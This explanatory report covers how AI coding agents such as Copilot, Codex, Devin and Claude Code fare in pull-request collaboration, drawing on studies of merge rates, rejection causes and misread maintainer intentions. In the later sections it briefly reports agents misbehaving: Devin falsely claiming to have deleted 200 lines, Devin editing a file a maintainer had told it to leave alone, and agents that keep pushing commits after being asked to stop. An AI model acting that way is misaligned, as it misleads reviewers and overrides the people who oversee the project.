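# How AI coding agents fail when they work with human developers through pull requests

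## How agents and developers work together through pull requests

A pull request is a proposed set of code changes, with a description and a discussion thread, that a software project can merge into its code or close unmerged. Both open-source projects and companies use pull requests. The project keeps its code in a *repository*, often hosted on GitHub. A contributor creates a *branch* (a separate line of work) in the repository, saves edits on the branch as *commits*, and opens a pull request to propose adding them to the main line. Other people then read the change, discuss it and ask for revisions.

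Since 2025 the contributor has often been a *coding agent*, a language model that runs in a loop with tools for reading a codebase, editing files, running commands and submitting changes. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity*, estimate that 15 to 20 percent of GitHub projects had adopted such agents to some extent. Popescu, Gros and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild*, cite an estimate that agents account for a tenth of public pull requests on GitHub. Besides producing working code, these agents have to find out what a project's maintainers want and answer people who object a day later.

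Robbes and colleagues describe a simple loop between the model and the software around it, called the *harness*. The harness sends the model a task description and checks the model's reply for tool calls, such as a request to open a file or run the tests. It carries these out (in some set-ups only after a person gives permission), adds the results to the record of the exchange and sends the whole record back to the model. The loop normally ends when one of the model's own replies marks the task as complete, though the harness can stop the run earlier.

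### One change from issue to merge

GitHub's own agent is a convenient example because its documentation is detailed. GitHub launched it in May 2025 as Copilot coding agent and now calls it Copilot cloud agent. Suppose a program crashes when its configuration file is empty, and a user reports this by filing an *issue*, which is a bug report or request on the project's page. A developer on the project assigns the issue to "Copilot", as they might to a colleague.

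Microsoft's training unit *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot coding agent tasks* lists the next steps. The agent adds an eyes emoji to the issue, creates a branch whose name begins with "copilot/" and, before finishing any code, opens a draft pull request that links back to the issue. A session then starts in a remote sandbox, a temporary machine on GitHub's automation service, where the agent can explore the code, edit it and run tests. GitHub says the agent also uses any custom instructions in the repository, such as how to run the code formatter. As it works, the agent pushes commits and updates the pull request's description with status messages.

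According to GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*, the agent can change only one repository per run, works on one branch at a time and opens exactly one pull request per task. A session stops after 59 minutes, and no setting extends it. That is more than enough time for an empty configuration file, but a bigger job can run out of time halfway, so GitHub advises splitting such jobs up beforehand.

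The project then runs *continuous integration* (CI), which automatically builds and tests each proposed change. The agent may already have run some of the same tests in its sandbox. If everything passes, the change satisfies the project's existing tests, but probably nobody wrote one for what an empty configuration file should mean.

The agent in this example has made the program fall back on default settings. A reviewer comments that ignoring an empty file hides mistakes and that the program should stop with a clear error. The comment mentions @copilot, which starts the agent again, and the agent pushes another commit and replies. A *review round* is one such cycle of reviewer comments followed by a revision or a reply. *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026), which presents a large dataset of agents' pull requests, reproduces a similar real case, from the assigned issue through a reviewer's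 feedback to Copilot's follow-up commit. The paper adds in a footnote that not all agents could respond to review comments. When an agent can't, a person has to pass the objection to it by hand or fix the code.

Finally, a *maintainer*, someone with authority to accept or refuse changes, merges or closes the pull request. GitHub stressed at launch that branch protections, the rules on who may change which branch and how, also apply to its agent, Copilot. If a project accepts commits only from listed authors, for example, Copilot may be unable to create or update a pull request there until someone grants it an exception.

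It is normal for a pull request to need revision before it is merged, with or without an agent. In *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025) compared 567 pull requests that developers made with the agent Claude Code between February and April 2025 to 567 that the same developers had made without it. Of the merged pull requests, 45.1 percent of those made with Claude Code and 41.5 percent of those made without it needed further changes after submission. A closed pull request doesn't by itself show that the agent did poorly either, since projects also close pull requests with sound code they don't need.

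GitHub has made the sequence more flexible since 2025. A developer on its website can now have Copilot research the code, write a plan and revise its work on a branch before any pull request exists, so the developer can catch misunderstandings before a reviewer spends time on the work. Requests made through some other tools, such as the issue trackers Jira and Linear, still lead straight to a pull request. Automations can also start the agent on a schedule or when an event occurs, such as the opening of an issue, in which case the agent may take up a task that nobody has looked at.

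### Why the exchange is asynchronous

A coding agent runs only when an assignment, a comment in the right form or a scheduled event starts it. When the run ends, the agent does nothing until the next trigger. If a reviewer's comment sits unanswered for a week, the agent may therefore have failed to deal with it, or nobody may have started the agent.

Each new run also begins with little memory of the last. The sandbox is temporary, so a later session has to reconstruct the task from the branch, the description, the discussion thread and the repository's instruction files. If the agent tried an approach in an earlier session and had a good reason to drop it, that reason may be lost unless the agent wrote it down. How much context carries over varies by product and changes over time. GitHub now offers an optional memory feature, still in preview, that stores details Copilot has worked out about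 a repository, and a session started from a Copilot chat keeps the chat's context.

The model receives only text and any images attached to the issue. It has no access to the meeting where the team agreed to retire the feature, or to a reviewer's facial expression. Robbes and colleagues cite an observational study of 19 developers who used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, in which the main barrier to effective use was that the agent lacked the developers' unwritten knowledge of the project. Those developers could supply the missing knowledge as they worked, but in a pull request the person who has it may be unavailable or unaware of the task.

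Pull requests slow down questions the most. An agent in a live session that is unsure whether an empty file should count as an error can ask and get an answer in ten seconds. In a pull request, the agent has to post the question and end its run, and then a person has to notice it and reply in a way that restarts the agent. That can take days. Guessing causes no immediate delay and produces something to review, so working through pull requests encourages agents to guess even when one short question would have saved a round of review.

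Live work in an editor reverses most of this. The agent edits files on the developer's own machine while the developer watches, and the developer can interrupt after the first wrong step or approve commands one at a time. A misreading wastes a minute when it might have wasted a review round. GitHub, in a document that also promotes the cloud agent, notes that decisions in a live session leave no trace unless someone commits them, whereas a pull request leaves commits and session logs that the whole team can inspect. This is a fair point, though the logs only help colleagues who have time to read them.

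A lot of real work falls between the two. Watanabe and colleagues show the typical pattern for Claude Code in early 2025, in which a developer directed the agent live at the command line, the agent wrote the code and generated the pull request, and people then pushed their own follow-up commits. The developer worked in conversation with the agent, while the reviewer received an ordinary pull request from a person who could answer a comment personally or pass it on to the agent.

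### Operator, reviewer and maintainer

An agent works with people in three roles. The *operator* is the person or organisation that starts the agent and on whose behalf it acts. In the example above, that was the developer who assigned the issue. The *reviewer* reads the change and comments on it, and the *maintainer* decides whether to merge it. On a public project almost anyone can comment, so a reviewer may have no authority and may be mistaken about what the project wants. The agent receives comments from all of these people in one thread, and has to work out from the text and the account names who has the authority to decide.

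Very often one person holds all three roles. Someone with a small project of their own asks an agent for a feature, looks over the pull request and merges it. The pull request is then little more than a checkpoint before merging. The agent only has to guess at the wishes of the person who wrote the request, and that person can reword it and try again if the result is wrong. Closing the pull request offends nobody, and the operator is free to waive almost any project rule the agent breaks.

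In a team, the operator and the reviewer are different people, but they know each other. The operator can walk over to the reviewer's desk and settle the question of the empty file in a minute, but the decision reaches the agent only if one of them writes it down.

The exchange changes most when the operator is a stranger to the project. The agent then takes instructions from someone with no standing there, for a change the maintainers may never have requested. If the operator wants the change merged but the project's written rules forbid part of what the agent is doing, the agent has conflicting instructions from the project and from the operator who started it. The maintainer may also be unable to restart the agent, because review comments go to an operator who may have lost interest. The operator only has to write a prompt of a sentence or two, while the maintainer has to read everything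 the agent produces. This imbalance is one reason some projects have limited or banned such contributions.

### The agents and the AIDev dataset

Most research on how agents and developers work together through pull requests covers six agents. The start-up Cognition introduced Devin in March 2024, at first without pull-request features. Anthropic released Claude Code as a research preview in February 2025. OpenAI's Codex, GitHub's Copilot coding agent and Google's Jules followed in May 2025. Cursor began as an editor for interactive coding, and its agent also submits pull requests.

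Researchers can study these agents at scale because each tends to leave a recognisable mark. The table lists the marks Popescu and colleagues searched for.

| Agent | Maker | Mark on its pull requests | In AIDev |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | OpenAI | Branch name begins with "codex/" | Yes |
| Copilot coding agent | GitHub | Branch name begins with "copilot/" | Yes |
| Cursor | Anysphere | Branch name begins with "cursor/" | Yes |
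| Devin | Cognition | Opened by Devin's bot account | Yes |
| Claude Code | Anthropic | Credit line naming Claude or Claude Code | Yes |
| Jules | Google | Opened by Jules's bot account | No |

Much of this research uses the AIDev dataset. Li and colleagues built it from 932,791 *agent-authored pull requests*, meaning that a coding agent wrote most of the code, whoever submitted the pull request. They come from 116,211 repositories and 72,189 developers, and collection ended on 1 August 2025. The AIDev paper does not list its detection rules, but Popescu and colleagues report that earlier work by Li's team used marks of this kind, especially branch prefixes.

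AIDev includes a subset of 33,596 pull requests from 2,807 repositories with more than 100 stars (a star is a GitHub user's bookmark, and a rough measure of popularity). Only this subset has the comments, reviews, commits and timelines needed to study collaboration. It contains 28,875 review verdicts, so at least 4,700 pull requests never received one. It also contains 4,923 links between pull requests and issues, so at most about 15 percent of the pull requests have a recorded issue behind them. Vendors present these agents as working from an issue through to a merge, but that path appears to be the minority case in this data.

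The marks are imperfect evidence of who wrote what. Robbes and colleagues note that some agents have a setting that controls whether they credit themselves in commits, and a developer can paste an agent's code into a branch with an ordinary name. A "codex/" branch shows where the work began, but not who wrote the last commit or answered the reviewer. *Agentic Much?* (2026), a study of how widely GitHub projects have adopted agents, used nearly 200 detection rules for 63 agents and checked random samples of about 400 flagged commits, files and pull requests for false positives. This check can catch human work that the rules wrongly flagged, but not agent work that they missed.

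Codex also accounts for far more pull requests than the other agents. GitHub searches by Robbes and colleagues in October 2025 returned about 2.1 million matches for "codex/" branches, against 338,000 for "copilot/" and 209,000 for "cursor/". An average over all agent-authored pull requests from that year may therefore largely describe Codex, so separate results for each agent are more trustworthy.

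AIDev's subset also leaves out repositories with very few stars, where Popescu and colleagues found that most agent pull-request work takes place. This is a serious gap for measuring the total volume of agent activity, but it may be closer to an advantage for studying how agents deal with other people, since many of the missing repositories are presumably one-person projects where the operator is also the maintainer. Studies also use different parts of the data. An earlier one by the AIDev team used 7,122 pull requests from repositories with more than 500 stars, so two results "from AIDev" may not describe the same pull requests.

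The most pressing limit is the age of the data. Codex and Copilot coding agent had been public for less than three months when collection stopped, and the models behind all of these agents have changed greatly since. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's *time horizon*, the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5, released in August 2025, raised the best time horizon from 1 hour 50 minutes to 2 hours 17 minutes, according to tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*, a series of forum posts. Progress had not slowed by November 2026. In METR's update that month on public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that the capabilities that matter for AI research and development are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

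## When a rejected pull request is the agent's failure

A study that only counts merges records the same rejection whether or not the agent was at fault. A project might close the agent's pull request about the empty configuration file without merging it because the agent ignored the reviewer's request for a clear error message. But it might also do so because a colleague fixed the crash that same morning, or because the team dropped configuration files altogether.

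Counting a rejected pull request as the agent's failure to work with people assumes that closing it was a bad outcome, that the agent caused that outcome, and that the written record shows this. Each assumption holds for some rejections, but all three probably hold together for only a minority of those in the 2025 data. Nobody can say how large that minority is, because projects so often close pull requests without recording why.

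### Merge rates and pull requests that are still open

The *merge rate* is the share of pull requests accepted into the project. Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026) calculated it in *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* for all 33,596 pull requests in AIDev's subset of more popular repositories. The overall rate was 71.5 percent, and the rates for individual agents ranged from 43.0 percent for Copilot to 82.6 percent for Codex. Pull requests still open when data collection ended count as unmerged, even if the project merged them later.

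Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected*, started from the same pull requests but left out the open ones, and got 55.0 percent for Copilot. Both studies count the same numbers of merged pull requests. Their totals differ by 2,312, which is the number of open pull requests that Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond Simpson's Paradox*. The difference in percentages therefore comes entirely from the denominator.

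| Agent | Pull requests | Merge rate with open ones counted (Ehsani and colleagues) | Merge rate with open ones left out (Nakashima and colleagues) | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 21,799 | 82.6% | 85.8% | 3.7% |
| Cursor | 1,541 | 65.2% | 74.6% | 12.6% |
| Claude Code | 459 | 59.0% | 71.3% | 17.2% |
| Devin | 4,827 | 53.8% | 55.5% | 3.2% |
| Copilot | 4,970 | 43.0% | 55.0% | 21.7% |
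| All five | 33,596 | 71.5% | 76.8% | 6.9% |

Copilot trails Devin by almost 11 points on one count and by half a point on the other, because only one of them includes open pull requests. Including them penalises an agent whose work is recent or waiting in a slow queue, but excluding them ignores pull requests that reviewers have abandoned without closing.

Whether a stalled pull request is open or closed can also depend on the product. Devin had a feature that automatically closed inactive pull requests, in one case after seven days. *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (Alam, Mondal and Roy, 2026) reports that projects merged nearly the same share of bug fixes from Copilot (42.4 percent) and Devin (42.9 percent), but 21.8 percent of Copilot's were still open, compared with 3.0 percent of Devin's. If the open ones are excluded, the merged share is 54 percent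 for Copilot and 44 percent for Devin. Some of that difference may exist only because Devin closed its stalled pull requests and Copilot left them open.

The published merge rates for Claude Code are further apart. Excluding open pull requests, Watanabe and colleagues found that projects merged 83.8 percent of its pull requests, compared with 71.3 percent in AIDev. The remaining 12-point gap comes from studying different pull requests. Watanabe's team included repositories with as few as 10 stars, stopped at the end of April 2025, and dropped 176 of Claude Code's pull requests because they could not find enough human pull requests to match them.

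The study compared Claude Code pull requests with ones that the same developers had made in the same repositories without it, which makes it the most informative comparison with human work from this period. Projects merged 91.0 percent of the pull requests made without Claude Code, about 7 points more than the share merged with it. The gap isn't a clean measure of the agent, because the developers chose which jobs to give it. Among the merged pull requests that the study classified, 18.8 percent of those made with Claude Code were for tests, compared with only 4.5 percent of the others.

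A looser comparison can reverse the result. Nakashima's team reports that 82.6 percent of 6,149 human pull requests in AIDev were merged, below Codex's 85.8 percent on the same count. Fair human baselines are also hard to find. *VeeReview* (2026) sampled 3,760 agent-authored pull requests and found no eligible human pull request in the same repository for 2,194 of them.

### Closed pull requests that did their job

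Some pull requests were never meant to be merged, so closing them doesn't show that the agent failed. Watanabe and colleagues read 92 rejected Claude Code pull requests and found five that existed only to trigger a project's automatic checks. Nakashima's team attributed 2.9 percent of the rejections of agents' pull requests to experiments, including one whose author only wanted to see how Copilot would handle the task.

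Unfinished drafts add to the number of rejected pull requests. Copilot starts each task by opening a draft, so even a task it never finishes leaves a pull request behind. Yu's team found that projects had merged only 6.2 percent of 528 Copilot pull requests whose commits credited no co-author. More than half had titles marking them as work in progress, and excluding those raises the rate to 13.3 percent. If another product's users review the code first and open a pull request only when they like it, that product will have a higher merge rate for work of the same quality. Codex's merge rate would fit this explanation, though merge data alone can't confirm it.

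Code can also enter a project without a recorded merge. A maintainer may *cherry-pick* a change, copying chosen commits onto the main line by hand. GitHub then stores no merge time, and *On the Relationship Between the Developer's Perceptible Race and Ethnicity* (2021), a study of millions of ordinary pull requests, had to count such cases as unmerged. *Influence of Technical and Social Factors for Introducing Bugs* (2018) cites an older warning that most merges happened outside GitHub's own merge function. That share has probably changed since, but studies of agents still rely on that recorded merge time. In one of the duplicates that Ehsani and colleagues quote, the maintainer closed the pull request because another one consolidated all the related code changes, so the agent's work may well have entered the project through that other pull request.

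A merge can hide a failure in the same way. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) read 364 merged pull requests for *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* and found visible reviewer involvement in 56 of them (15.4 percent). The agent revised its work after feedback in half of these, and a reviewer committed the corrections in the other half. One Copilot pull request in the repository primer/view_components counts as a success in the merge rate, although a reviewer pushed the missing fixes and merged it with no further revision from the agent.

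### What the rejection studies found

Several teams have read rejected pull requests one at a time to find out why projects closed them. Ehsani's team drew 600, balanced across the five agents, of which 38 had disappeared by the time of the analysis. The paper still divides by 600. On the 562 that the team could classify, the main results are:

- 228 (40.6 percent) closed with no meaningful human interaction
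- 142 (25.3 percent) duplicated work in another pull request
- 99 (17.6 percent) failed the project's builds or tests
- 13 (2.3 percent) fell under a heading called "agentic"

The paper's summary attributes a majority of rejections to the first group, but that group accounts for only 41 percent. The balanced sample also gives Claude Code as much weight as Codex, so these shares don't describe rejected agent work in general.

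The "agentic" heading is narrow and covers only 13 of the 562 pull requests. In nine of them, the agent ignored or misunderstood a reviewer's explicit instructions, and the other four had licensing problems, such as an unsigned contributor agreement. The team filed unwanted features (24), misunderstood tasks (7) and submissions to the wrong branch (2) under other headings, although in each of these the agent may have failed to find out what the project wanted. Adding them brings the total to 46, or 8.2 percent. Someone who thinks a competent contributor should check for existing work before starting could also add the 142 duplicates, which brings the share to 33.5 percent. The failure rate therefore ranges from about 2 percent to about 33 percent, depending on what counts as a failure of collaboration.

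I would be unfair to blame agents for every duplicate, though.

Two people can fix the same bug in the same week without either doing anything wrong, and an operator can assign several agents to one issue. Nakashima's team found that other changes had replaced 15.6 percent of the rejected human pull requests in their sample and 9.2 percent of the rejected agent pull requests.

Peralta's team sorted 353 rejections into "agentic failure" (35.7 percent), workflow causes (31.2 percent) and unknown (33.1 percent). "Agentic failure" here covers technical faults, as shown by failing tests or a reviewer's comment that the change didn't work, for example. It differs considerably from Ehsani's "agentic" heading, and its nearest counterpart in Ehsani's study is the 23.7 percent of pull requests with faulty code or failed checks. Workflow causes include duplicates, inactivity and pull requests submitted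 in the wrong place, though a misplaced pull request could easily be the agent's mistake.

Peralta and colleagues conclude that rejections substantially overstate agent error. The data partly support this, since nearly a third of rejections had a visible cause other than a technical fault. But technical faults account for 53 percent of the rejections with a visible cause, and would account for 69 percent of all rejections if every unknown case were also a technical failure. The mix of causes also varies by agent. In this sample, technical faults explained 48 percent of Codex's rejections and workflow causes explained 17 percent. For Devin, the figures were 24 and 45 percent.

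The table lists these studies with the others, including *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh, 2026), a study of rejected bug fixes. The table covers only agents' pull requests, and some of the technical shares combine several of a study's categories.

| Study | Rejections read | No reason found | Duplicated or replaced | Technical fault |
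|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ehsani and colleagues | 562 | 41% (no human interaction) | 25% | 24% |
| Peralta and colleagues | 353 | 33% | Within the 31% for workflow | 36% |
| Watanabe and colleagues | 92 | 64% | 12% | 4% |
| Nakashima and colleagues | 545 | 69% | 9% | 2% |
| Abujadallah and colleagues | 306 | 49% | 6% | 13% |
| Alam and colleagues | 326 | 4% | 22% | 39% |

The share of rejections attributed to technical faults ranges from 2 to 39 percent across six studies, even though five of them used the same dataset. Much of the spread seems to come from what each team accepted as evidence. Watanabe's and Nakashima's teams looked for a reason in the review discussion, but reviewers seldom gave one. The other teams also looked at test results, where failures are easy to see.

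However, a pull request that failed a check may have been rejected for another reason. Projects sometimes merge code before every check has passed. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) describes a Devin pull request that a reviewer merged after it had passed 13 of 15 checks. Also, a developer who has lost interest in a feature has no reason to fix its tests before closing the pull request.

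### Closures without an explanation

The two studies of bug fixes differ most on how often pull requests were rejected without explanation. Alam's team found no rationale in 4.0 percent of rejections, while Abujadallah's team found no clear reason in 49.3 percent. Abujadallah's team left out Codex, but that can't explain the gap. All 13 unexplained rejections in Alam's study came from the other four agents, so leaving out Codex would raise that study's 4.0 percent only to about 5.5 percent.

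Alam's coders inferred more, following linked issues to see whether another pull request had solved the problem and examining the code changes and commit history. They also agreed with each other more often, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82 compared with 0.61 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). But two people can consistently apply a rule that doesn't recover what the maintainer was thinking. The true share of closures that an outsider could explain is probably between the two results.

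Rejected pull requests often have no stated reason, whether a human or an agent wrote them. In Nakashima's sample, this was true of 62.4 percent of rejected human pull requests and 69.0 percent of rejected agent pull requests. The difference between agents was larger, from about 50 percent for Devin and Claude Code to more than 80 percent for Codex, Copilot and Cursor. A missing reason is therefore weak evidence of contempt for AI-written code.

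Claims that some rejection reasons apply only to agents need similar care. Nakashima's team lists seven reasons that appeared for rejected agent pull requests but not for rejected human ones, and one of them is "not sure". Another is excessive size, which accounted for eight of the 545 agent rejections, seven of them from Claude Code. If human rejections had the same rate as agent rejections overall, a sample of 109 would still contain no such cases about one time in five.

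Many agent pull requests have little or no record of review. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (Rahman, Rabbi and Zibran, 2026) found no review comments on 90.6 percent of the pull requests in the AIDev subset, and none on 98.2 percent of Codex's. A reviewer can approve without commenting, so these figures overstate how many went unreviewed. Duma and colleagues, cited in *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026), found no record of human review for 61.4 percent of agents' pull requests.

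Dropping rejected pull requests that were closed without explanation leaves a sensible sample for studying how collaboration breaks down, but a poor one for estimating how often it does. Nakashima's team offers simple filters for removing such cases, one of which excludes pull requests that their own authors closed within seven days. Developers who close their own agent's work have nobody to explain it to, so the remaining sample will contain a larger share of disputes between strangers.

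Newer data may have less of this problem. According to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), the share of agents' pull requests that received no review fell from over 50 percent to roughly 12 percent by February 2026, slightly below the human share of about 14 percent. At companies, however, merging without review may be becoming more common. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) cites the analytics vendor Faros AI, which found 31.3 percent more pull requests merged without review when its customers' AI use was highest than when it was lowest.

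### Tasks, size, repositories and users

Even if we knew why every pull request was rejected, agents' merge rates would be hard to compare because people use different agents for different work. Ehsani's team found that projects merged 84 percent of documentation changes but only 64 percent of bug fixes and 55 percent of performance improvements. The next table gives merge rates by agent from Rahman and colleagues, who included open pull requests in the denominator. It omits cells with fewer than ten pull requests.

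| Task | Codex | Cursor | Claude Code | Devin | Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation | 92% | 74% | 75% | 71% | 61% |
| Tests | 84% | 62% | – | 50% | 37% |
| New features | 81% | 60% | 57% | 54% | 38% |
| Refactoring | 80% | 65% | 50% | 57% | 48% |
| Bug fixes | 82% | 68% | 57% | 43% | 42% |
| Performance | 68% | 46% | – | 35% | 27% |

Differences in the mix of tasks explain almost none of Copilot's low merge rate. Bug fixes made up 40 percent of Copilot's pull requests and 20 percent of Codex's, but if Copilot had kept its own merge rate for each type of task and worked on Codex's mix, its overall rate would still have been about 43 percent. The categories are coarse, though, and a "bug fix" can mean correcting a misspelt error message or a fault that appears once a month under heavy load.

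Unmerged pull requests tend to be only slightly larger than merged ones. Ehsani's team measured the difference with Cliff's delta, which is the chance that a random unmerged pull request is larger than a random merged one, minus the chance of the reverse. The result for changed lines was 0.17, or odds of roughly 58 to 42. According to the paper's text, each changed line lowers the odds of merging by about 1 percent, but its regression coefficient implies a drop of just under 3 percent for 10,000 lines. Failed checks were a stronger signal, with each one lowering the odds by about 15 percent. Size is also hard to adjust for, because a large change may be what the operator asked for, or it may be part of the failure, as when the agent rewrites five files to fix one line.

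The repository makes a much bigger difference to whether a pull request is merged. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues collected closed pull requests from popular Python repositories up to November 2025 and fitted a statistical model that gives each repository its own baseline merge rate. Projects had merged about 90 percent of Codex's pull requests, but the model's estimate for a typical repository was 73.5 percent. Claude Code's rate rose from 76 percent to an estimated 84.3 percent, the highest of the agents, although its lead over Codex could be due to chance. The estimates for Cursor, Copilot and Devin were 63.9, 59.6 and 43.0 percent. Codex's lead in the raw figures therefore seems to be due in large part to repositories that merge nearly everything.

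Yu and colleagues found that for four of the five agents, pull requests that credited a co-author were merged more often than the others, by as much as 41 percentage points for Copilot. When the data for all five agents is pooled, the result reverses. Projects merged 53.8 percent of the pull requests that credited a co-author and 79.8 percent of the others, which misleadingly suggests that human help did harm. This reversal between grouped and pooled data, known as Simpson's paradox, occurred because Codex accounted for 65 percent of the data, had a high merge rate and rarely credited a co-author.

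The new result also weakened under closer comparison. Devin's 34-point advantage shrank to under 2 points when the team compared pull requests within the same repository. Copilot's advantage fell to about 5 points when the team also excluded single-commit pull requests, though too few remained to rule out a moderate effect. The team recommends against publishing merge rates pooled across agents, and Ehsani's 71.5 percent is such a rate.

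The remaining confounder is who worked with the agent. *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects* (Raida and Hou, 2026) examined 25,264 merged or closed pull requests made with Copilot, Codex and Claude Code between May and July 2025. In 78.9 percent of them, one developer was the only reviewer and the only person who committed code. The paper counts 19,488 such pull requests, which is 77.1 percent of the full sample, so the published percentage probably leaves out some rare patterns. In another 9.8 percent, one person reviewed and only the agent committed code.

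Raida and Hou take the main pattern to mean that one developer reviews and modifies the agent's work. The finding that one person was in charge is more secure than the claim that this person modified the work, which is doubtful. Peralta's team found reviewers' commits in only one of 167 merged Codex pull requests. Yu's team found 23,200 pull requests with a person recorded as both author and committer, more than Codex's total. This suggests that many commits written by agents carry a developer's name.

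The person who closes an agent's pull request is presumably often the agent's operator. Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues found in *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) that submitters merged 77.5 percent of merged agent-authored pull requests themselves, against 57.6 percent of merged human-authored ones. When operators close their own agent's pull request, the agent may have misunderstood the request, or the operators may no longer want the feature.

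Involving more than one person in a pull request doesn't appear to change the merge rate. Raida told Help Net Security, for *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents*, that projects merged 81.2 percent of pull requests with a single reviewer and 80.3 percent of those with several people involved. But single reviewers mostly handled features and groups mostly handled fixes, so the similarity could be a coincidence.

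*Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites a 2014 study of 659,501 pull requests in which a contributor's earlier dealings with the project raised the chance of acceptance more than including tests did. An agent run by a trusted maintainer has some of that advantage over the same agent run by a stranger.

### What merge data can show about particular failures

Merge rates are most useful when the repository, the users and the kind of work stay roughly the same while something else changes. The record of one agent's ten months in dotnet/runtime comes closer to these conditions than any average over thousands of projects. Rejections also give an idea of wasted effort. Among the bug fixes whose rejection Abujadallah's team traced to implementation problems, the median pull request had 103 changed lines for a reviewer to read.

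Merge data mostly helps researchers who study individual failures find threads worth reading. An agent that misjudges what maintainers want will have more pull requests closed, but so will one that works on unpopular features. Researchers can separate these two causes better by asking maintainers to judge patches that already pass the tests. An agent can also misread review comments and still get its pull request merged, so the failure doesn't appear in the count of rejections. Mazloomzadeh's team describes a case in which a maintainer told Devin not to edit a file and then had to write "you still edited the file, just revert the whole thing". Devin eventually complied, and the project merged the pull request.

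Projects with the strictest rules are largely missing from the data. Yoshioka's team points out that AIDev naturally excludes repositories that prohibit AI-generated pull requests, and a project that turns pull requests off drops out of every later sample. It is just as hard to see when an agent keeps pushing commits after a maintainer has asked it to stop, because the result is an ordinary rejection or, if the maintainer gives in, a merge.

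Either reviewers or the agent can abandon a pull request, so "abandonment" is easy to misread. Ehsani's largest category, "reviewer abandonment", covers pull requests that people never engaged with. A count of inactive pull requests may also include those where a reviewer commented and the agent never replied. The model may not be the cause of some of these missing replies. Abujadallah's team attributed 26 of 306 rejected fixes to the agent's provider, including sessions that failed and accounts that hit a usage limit.

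False reports are the hardest failures to find by studying rejected pull requests, because a reviewer who believes a false report is more likely to merge. One such case is in the data because the reviewer checked Devin's claim to have deleted 200 lines, and Ehsani's team quotes an angry comment about the claim from the rejected pull request.

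## Misjudging what maintainers want

An agent misjudges what a maintainer wants when it follows the issue, or a plausible reading of it, but submits a change the maintainer wouldn't accept. The code may run correctly and pass every test. In the example of the empty configuration file, falling back on default settings stopped the crash, but the reviewer wanted an error message.

The most direct evidence that agents misjudge what maintainers want comes from maintainers' reviews of individual finished patches and from logs of developers correcting an agent as it worked.

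### Instructions, intentions and coding errors

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes what a developer explicitly asks for (*instructions*) from what the developer actually wants (*intentions*). One of the sessions it analyses shows how the two can differ. A developer working on a website of trending memes asked an agent, "could we paginate?" The agent agreed and built infinite scroll, which loads more memes as the visitor moves down the page. When the developer asked how to get to the next page, the agent replied that there was no need to navigate by hand.

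People use "pagination" loosely for both page numbers and infinite scroll, so the agent didn't disobey the developer. It chose a meaning the developer apparently didn't intend. If the developer had written "add page numbers, not infinite scroll" and the agent had built infinite scroll anyway, it would have broken an instruction, and anyone could have spotted that by comparing the request with the result. If the agent had built page numbers but repeated the last meme from page one at the top of page two, it would have understood the request and made a coding error.

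A simple test would catch the repeated meme. Tests are much less help with the misread intention, because whoever writes them must first decide what "paginate" means. An agent that takes it to mean infinite scroll will test that the infinite scroll works, and the test will pass even though the maintainer wanted something else.

It isn't always fair to expect an agent to know what maintainers want. Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh (2025), in *Theory of Mind in Action*, call an instruction *incomplete* if it leaves out information needed to choose an action, and *ambiguous* if it has two or more plausible readings. In either case, the project may still contain the answer. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* audits SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of coding tasks taken from real repositories. It distinguishes ambiguity that a contributor can resolve by studying nearby code and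 conventions from true underspecification. For example, if every other list on the meme site has numbered pages, the agent could have found that convention in the code. If the trending page is the only list, the code doesn't settle the matter, and the agent can only ask or make its choice easy to see. OpenAI estimated that about 30 percent of the benchmark's tasks were broken, in some cases because hidden tests enforced requirements that nobody could reasonably have inferred, so an agent could fail those tasks without having misjudged anything.

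With pull requests, the agent's operator and the project's maintainers may also want different things. An operator might be happy to get infinite scroll on a site whose maintainers decided against it two years ago. An agent that adds it has understood its operator correctly, but the maintainers will still reject the pull request.

### What an issue leaves out

Much of what a maintainer wants, such as the scope of the change, never appears in the issue. In another of the sessions that Tang and colleagues analysed, a developer asked why the second slide of a presentation was in landscape format. The agent treated the question as a complaint and changed the format to 4:3, but the developer wanted the whole presentation in 16:9 landscape. In a pull request, the same habit turns a small request into edits all over the codebase.

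Some maintainers refuse work outright if it changes more than they asked for. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark for which open-source maintainers wrote the acceptance criteria. Its scope checks can restrict which files an agent changes, how many lines it changes, and whether an edit must stay inside a single function. But an agent can also fail by doing only the literal minimum. *FrontierCode 2.0* (Cognition, 2026) describes criteria for thoroughness in the benchmark's second version. If the prompt reports a bug in one part of the code and the same bug exists in a sibling part, the agent should fix both. A rule such as "keep the change small" is therefore not enough. The agent has to work out why the maintainer wants the change, then fix the sibling bug without tidying up the rest of the file.

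Maintainers also have in mind what the project is for and how they like to build it. An agent that misunderstands the project's purpose submits unwanted features. Ehsani and colleagues quote a maintainer who didn't know what one agent's pull request was and wrote that "it doesn't look like it belongs in our repo". Agents may also write working code that ignores what is already there because they miss how the project builds things.

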